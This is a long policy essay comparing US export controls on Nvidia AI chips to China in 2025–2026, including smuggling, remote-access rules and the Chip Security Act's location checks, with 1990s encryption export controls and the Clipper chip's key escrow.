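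Although a Taiwanese company makes the chips, they also had to ship from the United States, which let the government charge a 25% tariff as they passed through. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

China then became the main obstacle. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even as more buyers got licences. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had their first chips but had to keep most of their American allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI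 chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

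### Smuggling and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and blamed the supply chain, saying the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer".

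Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips. According to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, Nvidia tried to inspect chips it had shipped there, which often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. Huang got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want inspectors to look in all the boxes, and Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. The Justice Department is also investigating.

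Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range supports Ansari's criticism that the controls depend on knowing where chips go after a sale but provide no means of finding out. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check a chip's location.

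A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without breaking the limit on exports to China. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites press reports that two companies under American sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, used A100s through a cloud provider. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said Chinese developers were remotely accessing American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

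### The rules in December 2026

Commerce had acted on remote access two weeks before that hearing. The rule that took effect on 19 November covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading AI company uses.

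The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies operating there. Commerce considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

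Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include the January policy on the H200. So Commerce still reviews applications to sell H200s in China case by case, although Nvidia isn't shipping any. It applies a presumption of denial to faster chips, and to chips, even H200s, that a Chinese company wants for a site outside China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, an unusual arrangement. Authority over the encryption controls had been similarly divided, with the NSA strongly influencing decisions that the State Department formally made.

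### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that the controls have constrained Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have since rented chips across Southeast Asia and applied for H200s despite the tariff and the conditions. They would be unlikely to do so if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, and output has probably grown since, but three times that many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

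Gupta and colleagues argue that the controls have failed. They found that Tencent, by its own account, trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which were legal at the time, and that the model matched or beat other leading models with published weights. Tencent made up for the slower chips with better software. The model consists of many specialized parts and uses only some for each word, which saves computation. Tencent also used numbers with fewer bits in its calculations and divided the model's data among many chips to fit it in memory. The researchers also found Tencent projects that had used A100s and H100s, which the rules restricted.

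The study shows that a TPP limit doesn't stop a rich company from training a good model. It is weaker evidence that the controls have no effect, because it compared models with ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, not with the best that American companies kept private. Chinese companies could also buy A100s legally until 2022, and the H100 project used only eight chips. Better software helps both countries, since American developers can use the same methods on faster hardware, but it may reduce the advantage of having more chips.

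The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls work. The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. People who think the controls are failing consider that a short lead for so much effort. Supporters reply that it would be shorter without them. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been otherwise, just as nobody could say how much export limits slowed the spread of encryption in the 1990s. A lag of several months is consistent with controls that raise costs but let some chips through.

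James reports that domestic chips have taken over much of China's market. But Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. The domestic chips' market share is therefore poor evidence that they are as good as foreign ones.

### Nvidia's argument for selling

Huang has been the most prominent advocate of looser limits, and Reuters reported that the January 2026 decision followed months of his lobbying. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) recounts that Huang told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". On this view, China has AI chips despite American controls, and the controls give Huawei customers and the money to improve, while Chinese developers stop writing software for American hardware.

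American software companies made nearly the same case in the 1990s. They said foreign buyers would get strong encryption anyway, so the controls would make American firms lose sales and eventually their lead. Foreign encryption products were still a weak substitute in 1996, but a competitor needed only some programmers and a published algorithm to catch up. Huawei needs advanced factories, and the United States and its allies restrict the machines that go into them. This foreign availability argument is therefore weaker for chips than it was for encryption, at least until China can make enough good chips.

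The events of 2026 also count against Huang's version. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited how many could enter China, so the sales did little to keep the country dependent on American chips. Huang could reply that Beijing had already decided not to rely on American suppliers because of the controls. That is probably partly right, though China was subsidizing its chip industry years before 2022.

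Both sides of this dispute now appeal to national security. In the encryption fights, software companies mostly talked about lost sales and customers' privacy, but Huang told senators that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Scott cited the same race to argue for shutting China out. Commerce has used national security to justify both tightening and loosening controls, citing the need to limit China's military for its 2023 restrictions and the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI for its 2026 relaxation.

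## The Clipper chip and key escrow

The export rules did not stop companies from selling strong encryption to Americans. In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011), a memoir by a cryptographer who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, the government worried that criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new NSA design, the Clipper chip, and promised to buy many of the boxes. AT&T recalled the DES version.

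Clipper was the first product built for key escrow, an arrangement in which someone stores a copy of each user's key, or the means to rebuild it, for the government to use under legal authority. Blaze remembers the design as a hurried response to AT&T's plans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, dated the idea to about 1989. Both may be right, since the NSA could have already had the concept when it rushed to design the chip.

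### The argument for a spare key

A classified FBI report from 1992 warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities" (Jarvis and Martin, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*). The FBI wanted police to be able to decrypt any device in real time and wanted to ban devices that didn't allow this. The Clinton administration chose a voluntary scheme instead. In *Public Encryption Management*, its announcement of 16 April 1993, the White House asked manufacturers to install the Clipper chip but left open whether the government would later restrict other encryption. Ten months later the administration said it had no intention of doing so.

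Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, recalls Vice President Al Gore saying that key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue", whereas every other option required unsatisfying compromises. Gore publicly called encryption "a law and order issue" in *Statement of the Vice President* (1994) and added that it had huge strategic value, citing the codebreaking of the Second World War. This framing combined police and intelligence concerns, although the chip's escrow procedures dealt only with wiretaps.

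Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the fullest academic case for Clipper. In a 1994 Newsday article excerpted in *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a university course page, she called it "folly" to put all communications beyond the reach of lawful wiretaps, given the threat of organized crime and terrorism. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, Denning (1995) argued that a strong government standard without key escrow would almost certainly protect criminals. Police had already found files they couldn't read on computers seized in child pornography cases, because the suspects had encrypted them with PGP.

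Denning also described the objections fairly. Some critics thought society needed protection from the government more than the government needed wiretaps. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that a bad government with the wrong technology could watch all its opponents, and that such a government "could very well be the last government we ever elect". Others objected that the NSA had designed the system in secret, or that foreigners wouldn't buy a product whose keys the United States held.

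The simplest objection was that criminals would avoid a chip the government had announced it could decrypt. Denning replied that criminals might use it anyway if it became the standard, because they would need to communicate with everyone else. This is plausible, since criminals have long talked on ordinary telephones they knew the police could tap, but the argument assumes that most other people would use Clipper.

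### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. At the speed of the machine EFF built in 1998, trying every 80-bit key would take about 430,000 years. The government let a small panel of outside experts examine Skipjack but kept it classified and allowed it only in tamper-resistant chips. The secrecy kept anyone from writing a version of Skipjack without key escrow.

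The chip relied on several keys:

- The session key encrypted a single conversation. The two telephones agreed on a new one for each call.
- The unit key was different for each chip, and the factory installed it permanently.
- The family key was the same in all the chips that could talk to one another.

The government could rebuild any unit key from two components, one held by NIST and the other by a division of the Treasury Department. The key had a 1 wherever the components' bits differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so components 1011 and 0110 would give the key 1101. A thief with only one component would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would remain equally likely. Cutting the key in half would have been much less safe, since someone who stole 40 of its 80 bits could find the rest by trying at most 2^40 combinations.

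At the start of each call, the chip sent what the designers called a Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, gives its contents:

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the sending chip | 32 bits | Identifies the unit key the police need |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Allows the police to decrypt the call |
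| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to test whether the field is valid |

The chip encrypted all 128 bits with the family key. The receiving chip decrypted nothing until it received a valid access field, so users couldn't simply leave the field out.

### From court order to plain speech

The White House explained how police would listen to a suspect who used Clipper:

1. The police get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and record the encrypted call along with its access field.
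2. A special decryption device uses the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number.
3. The police send the serial number and proof of their authority to both agencies, and each agency releases its component.
4. The device combines the components into the unit key.
5. The unit key decrypts the session key.
6. The session key decrypts the conversation.

The unit key would decrypt every call made with the chip, including calls the court order didn't cover. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that once a wiretap ended, the police would have to certify that they could no longer decrypt the suspect's calls. On the prototype device, someone had to shut off access by hand, but NIST promised that later versions would do it automatically. Each chip's unit key was permanent, because users could otherwise have replaced the one the government knew. NIST expected the system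 to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

NIST also conceded that a user could encrypt a message with DES before passing it through the chip. The police would discover this only after obtaining the key components and removing the chip's encryption.

### Blaze's forged access field

In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Skipjack's protection while making the access field useless to the police. The NSA had given him a prototype computer card whose chip used the same cipher and access field as Clipper, and had agreed that he could publish his findings.

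The weakness was in the checksum. A receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key in the access field. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

Blaze wrote a program that generated random strings and tested them on the user's own card until one passed. The user then sent that string instead of the real access field. An unmodified chip at the other end would accept it and decrypt the message normally, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a meaningless key. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search took

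65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

With 60 cards working at once, the search would take less than 45 seconds. That was too long for the start of a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used the method. Two people who wanted to avoid the escrow system didn't need to search, because the receiver's chip could generate a valid access field and feed it back to itself without the sender transmitting one.

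A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years, but the 128-bit field had no spare room. Blaze suggested making room by sending only 64 bits of the session key and letting the police guess the other 16, which would take them a few seconds. Making the chip lock after too many invalid fields would have let an attacker disable people's devices by adding noise to the line.

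The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its "basic design objective" of secure communications that police could still wiretap. This was a reasonable defence of Clipper as a telephone chip, since Blaze agreed that the search was probably impractical for live calls. The defence was weaker for the plan to extend escrow to computers, where people could share a program that defeated escrow as easily as they shared any other software.

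### Few buyers

The Commerce Department approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, despite the heavy opposition described in *Clipper news* (1994), a mailing-list bulletin. The White House also allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries (*Statement of the Press Secretary*, 1994). Weitzner (1994) reported in *FLASH*, an EFF bulletin, that six days after the announcement Vice President Gore told an advisory committee that the policy had serious flaws and that the question of who held the keys needed more thought.

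The administration hoped its own purchases would start a market, and planned to buy several thousand devices with money confiscated from criminals. The FBI bought roughly 9,000 of AT&T's boxes, which sold for over $1,000 each. Hardly anyone else bought them, and no other company made a complete product with the chip. NIST had told the Senate that the standard should stay in effect no matter how few private buyers it had.

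Blaze attributes the failure partly to cost. By the 1990s, software could encrypt data for almost nothing, but Clipper required a special chip. People also had reasons to distrust the escrow system, though the sales figures can't show how much this mattered. Few Americans encrypted their calls at all, and many would have refused to pay $1,000 for an encryption device even without key escrow. Sales of AT&T's DES version would have been a useful comparison, but the government's deal with AT&T took it off the market.

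### From key escrow to key recovery

Gore (1994) wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell in July 1994, the day before the House was due to debate her bill to loosen the encryption export rules. He offered to work with industry on a different escrow system for computers, which could run in software, would use an unclassified algorithm and would be exportable. Private companies could hold the keys and would be strictly liable for releasing one without legal authority. The administration kept the existing export limits while it studied them, and kept Clipper for telephones, but EFF (1994) called Clipper "a dead end".

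The administration turned this into a formal offer in August 1995. Companies could export software with keys of up to 64 bits, instead of the usual 40, if approved private agents held the spare keys. The government no longer insisted on holding the keys itself or on using a secret cipher and a special chip. But the limit on key length suggests that officials didn't fully trust the new system, since length hardly matters to a government that can always obtain the key. They probably expected some users to disable the escrow feature, which is easier to do in software than on a chip.

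The October 1996 export policy, which included the temporary 56-bit offer, removed the limit on key length for products with key recovery, the government's new name for escrow. Large companies could also hold their own keys, provided that the employees who released a key to the police could keep the release secret from the key's user.

That month a group of companies led by IBM formed the Key Recovery Alliance to develop products that would qualify. They had good reason to want the export relief, because in the mid-1990s a vendor generally needed a separate licence for each foreign customer who bought software with a key longer than 40 bits, as ASIS International's *Decoding Encryption Policy* (2014) explains. Some of their customers also wanted a way to recover files after an employee lost a key or left the company.

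But customers had little use for recovering the key to a telephone call, because if the key failed they could hang up and call again. FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee that July (*Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, 1997) that sensible companies would insist on key recovery for stored files, but that only the police needed to decrypt communications in transit, so a voluntary market would not meet police needs. In September, according to McCullagh's *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*, the FBI asked senators to require a spare key in every encryption product sold in the United States, "like an airbag in a car". The government's concessions to industry had made key recovery more convenient for companies, but they gave customers no reason to make their calls available to the police.

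### The 1997 report on key recovery

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, published a technical study of all such schemes. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) started from what governments required rather than examining each product separately. Governments required access to both calls and stored files, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request. The researchers argued that any system that met these requirements would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption.

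The most direct risk was that someone else would use the government's access. A dishonest employee at a recovery agent could sell keys, and a thief who broke into one agent might be able to read the messages of thousands of customers. Splitting keys between agents would reduce this risk but at least double the cost of storing them, and someone would still have to reassemble the key quickly. Users had the most to lose from a mistake or a fraud, but they could not notice one because the system hid each key release from them.

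Key recovery would also make old conversations vulnerable. Two telephones can create a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. A recovery system has to preserve some means of rebuilding the key, and anyone who stole that years later could decrypt a recording of the call.

Abelson and colleagues thought the scale would make all this worse. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and there were over 800 encryption products worldwide. For each request, a recovery agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order, find the right key and send it securely, all within two hours. Electronic proof of identity would also depend on keys, so a criminal who obtained an officer's signing key could forge requests for many other keys.

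The study projected a total cost of many billions of dollars. Recovery agents would need trusted staff around the clock, companies would have to redesign their products, and the government would have to inspect both the agents and the products. Users would pay for the service and have to keep track of an agent that might go bankrupt or be sold while it still held their keys. These were rough judgments, because nobody had built a system of this size. The study did not estimate the probability of a serious breach.

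Abelson and colleagues also read too much into Clipper's failures. They warned that a recovery system would probably have hidden flaws that exposed users' data, and they cited Clipper as an example of how hard such systems were to design. But the flaw Blaze had found could stop the police from reading a user's messages. It didn't help anyone read them, as Blaze's own paper had stressed. Clipper was good evidence that even the NSA could make mistakes in an escrow system, but weaker evidence that those mistakes would help thieves.

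### Was the access worth some weakness?

Someone could accept the whole technical argument and still support key recovery. Societies accept some insecurity to help the police and emergency services, and Freeh asked the senators whether they would allow buildings that firefighters couldn't enter. On this view, policy makers had to decide whether the benefit of solving crimes would outweigh the harm from stolen keys and the extra costs. Abelson and colleagues had left such political questions to others.

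Supporters rarely argued this way, though. Freeh said the FBI was not asking anyone to compromise their security, and Denning judged that Clipper's safeguards would make the risk from stolen or misused keys "negligible". That judgment was easier to defend for one chip with two government key holders than for thousands of private agents around the world. Abelson and colleagues said in their 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, that advocates had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

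Freeh offered little evidence of benefits. Encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-authorized surveillance efforts in 1996, up from 5 in 1995. Among cases with electronic evidence, the share involving encryption or passwords had risen from 2% to 7% over three years. Freeh also mentioned that Russian intelligence had told the spy Aldrich Ames to encrypt files, but a foreign intelligence service would hardly have chosen a product whose keys the FBI could get. His better example was a plot to bomb the United Nations and two New York tunnels, which the FBI had stopped with the help of wiretaps.

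The FBI's main argument was that wiretaps would stop working if telephones and computers came with strong encryption and no key recovery. Freeh acknowledged that some criminals would always avoid key recovery, but expected others to use whatever came with their products. By 2010 strong encryption was common and key recovery had disappeared, yet police reported encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it didn't prevent them from getting the evidence in any of the six. According to Blaze, investigators adapted, often by getting the message or the key from a computer at one end.

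Those figures count only the wiretaps that police carried out. They leave out cases in which investigators expected encryption and didn't apply for a wiretap, and computers and telephones that police seized but couldn't open. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the FBI's warning in 1997 that encryption without key recovery would "devastate" its ability to fight crime.

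## Location checks in AI chips compared with the Clipper chip

In August 2025 Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building controls into AI chips. Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to catch smugglers by making exporters show where their advanced chips are. By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to use its own location check.

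### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House version a week later with three more members from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The House text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification, a technical check that a chip is where it is allowed to be.

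The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It requires a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce decides which mechanisms count. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, had already allowed alternatives to an electronic check, such as an American company's certification that it keeps secure control of its chips. On-site inspections can also count.

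Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring in the missing chips, or move out chips that shouldn't be there. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also compared the deadlines in the two versions:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
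|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish a study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms that the study finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the study |

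If the president signed the March version in December 2026, basic checks could come as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman blames the delays on pressure from the chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that March. Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it.

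On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the Act's requirements could still differ from those in the March version.

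### Measuring distance by delay

The electronic check relies on the fact that a signal takes time to travel. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip.
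4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number has to be new each time, or someone could record an old answer and replay it from a machine close to the server.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the distance is at most half of what light covers in the measured time:

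maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours, and both the network equipment and the chip add delays. An operator could use radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, but that would raise the limit to only 1,500 kilometres.

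An operator can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server through fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. An answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen. The same response time to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because China's southern border is only about 800 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the possible area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

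The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says location checks are accurate to about 50 miles. The fund is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Such accuracy requires nearby servers and very little unexplained delay, because each extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

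### What the check misses

A location check can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips stay there and pass every check. A location check also can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is about 15 miles from central Singapore, so even a check as accurate as the more optimistic estimate might not show which country a chip was in.

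A chip that doesn't respond to a location check might be broken, offline or in a smuggler's warehouse, and the lack of a response doesn't show which. It could still help investigators, who could ask the last known buyer about the chip within weeks instead of years. They would need staff to do so, and the manufacturer would need good records of which chip went to whom.

The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a machine near the server, and that machine would answer on time while the chip was in China. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each one, which might be too much work for a shipment of thousands. A software flaw or a theft of keys from the manufacturer could remove that obstacle. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

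Nvidia offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which uses response times and other server data to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets these companies prove the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, and Nvidia said the number was growing. Nvidia did not give a starting date or say what would happen to a company that refused.

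The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of location checks exist on the older H100. Most chips already smuggled are probably too old for the tool, and their new owners have no reason to install it.

### Stronger controls

Researchers have proposed mechanisms that would do more than report a location:

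- An expiring licence would let a chip run at full speed only while it held a recent, digitally signed permission. A smuggled chip would stop being useful when its licence ran out.
- A geofence would slow or stop a chip outside a permitted area.
- A connection limit would let chips work in small groups but not in the huge clusters that developers use to train leading models.
- A usage meter would record how much computing a chip had done, so that inspectors could look for undeclared training runs.

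Controls built into AI chips are mostly designs and prototypes. Their basic parts, such as signed software and protected keys, are already common in computers. But the owner of a smuggled chip can open it in a laboratory and spend as long as it takes to defeat the control. Resisting such attacks would probably require new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture, but a software update can add a basic location check to chips that already have suitable keys.

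### Nvidia's warning and Beijing's accusation

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

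Days later Nvidia published its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It said a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia cited Clipper as the precedent, saying that researchers had found fundamental flaws in it, that its central store of keys was a target for attackers, and that its backdoor had made people distrust it.

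Nvidia was right about the central store of keys, but its account of Clipper's flaws was misleading. The flaw Matt Blaze found let users hide messages from the police but did not let outsiders read them. Nvidia's statement also described its chips in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines, but the Chip Security Act covers chips on the advanced export list, which are mostly for data centres.

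The statement did not mention location checks or the bill, but it accepted that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this line in its defence of the bill but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the bill could make a location check compulsory. Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign neoclouds, so it is no longer optional for them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the move departed from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

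The Action Fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. The fund's defence also predates the March 2026 changes.

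### Testing the comparison

The fund's better argument is that location checks would tell the government less than Clipper did. Clipper gave the police the content of conversations, while a location check reveals only a chip's approximate location, not what it is computing. Chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use, which can show when a training run is under way. But customers who collect such data for maintenance may still object to sharing their chips' location with the American government. The March text lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would show where other countries' AI data centres are.

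The two systems also store different secrets. The agencies that held Clipper's key components could together decrypt every call a device had made. In a location check, the private key stays in the chip and the server needs only the public one, so there is no central collection of keys that could decrypt customers' data. The manufacturer does hold the key it uses to sign software updates, and a thief who obtained it could tamper with chips around the world, but that danger exists with or without the bill.

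The harm from defeating a location check depends on who defeats it. If an owner fakes a chip's location, the government loses track of the chip, but other customers are unharmed. This is close to what Blaze did to Clipper. It would be worse if an attacker used a bug in the checking software to get into the data centre. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory checks would endanger the systems that depend on the chips. The Action Fund replies that the checks would use secure channels already built into the chips. That lowers the risk, but any new software can have bugs, and FREAK showed how long a feature added for export rules can stay in use. Neither group estimates the risk.

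Clipper's cipher was classified, so outsiders couldn't examine it freely. The principle behind a location check is public, and anyone can verify the arithmetic. Outsiders' access to the software would depend on the manufacturers and the Commerce Department. Publishing the software would help, since the check's security should rest on the chip's key, not on a secret method.

The two cases are less alike in their buyers. Clipper depended on people choosing to buy it, and hardly anyone did. AI chips go to companies that spend millions or billions of dollars, employ security staff and already monitor their equipment. These companies have few alternatives of similar quality, so a compulsory check would probably not stop many of them from buying the chips.

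Foreign buyers could still become suspicious. After the regulator's summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Beijing also wanted them to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have been a pretext, but the American debate over tracking made the accusation easier to believe. The Action Fund thinks location checks could increase sales elsewhere, because Washington could allow more exports to countries with a smuggling risk if it could see where the chips went. This is plausible, though the bill does not promise looser limits.

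### Where the Clipper objection applies

The warning about Clipper applies much more to remote disabling than to location checks. Someone would have to hold the keys that switch chips off or renew their licences, and a thief who got those keys could shut down data centres in many countries at once. The American government could also threaten to shut them down in a trade dispute, and even friendly governments would have to plan for that. Splitting the keys among several holders would reduce the risk of theft, as it did for Clipper, but would do little to reassure a foreign buyer if all the holders were American.

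A simple location check gives the government no access to customers' data, so the fear that a thief could exploit such access mostly doesn't apply. But Clipper also showed that it is hard to make a device work against its owner, and that problem does apply to location checks. The Action Fund describes the checking software as "controlled by the chip's owner", but an owner who could freely change the software or the key could also fake the result. Catching a dishonest owner requires some part of the system to be beyond the owner's control. Clipper had a part that was supposed to be beyond the user's control, and Blaze got around it with only a prototype card and some time.

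The bill's supporters can accept that some smugglers will beat the location check, since even an imperfect one would make smuggling slower and more expensive. But the check would not disable a chip that had already reached China. If smuggling continues, the study of stronger mechanisms will give officials a reason to consider remote disabling, which could stop such a chip from working but would bring back the danger of centrally held keys.

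## Why the United States gave up most encryption controls

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that American companies could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer abroad. It had already been backing away from key recovery, its scheme for storing spare keys. The best-supported explanation for both retreats is that software companies convinced officials that the controls would drive away foreign customers. The courts and Congress probably mattered too, though more for the export decision than for key recovery.

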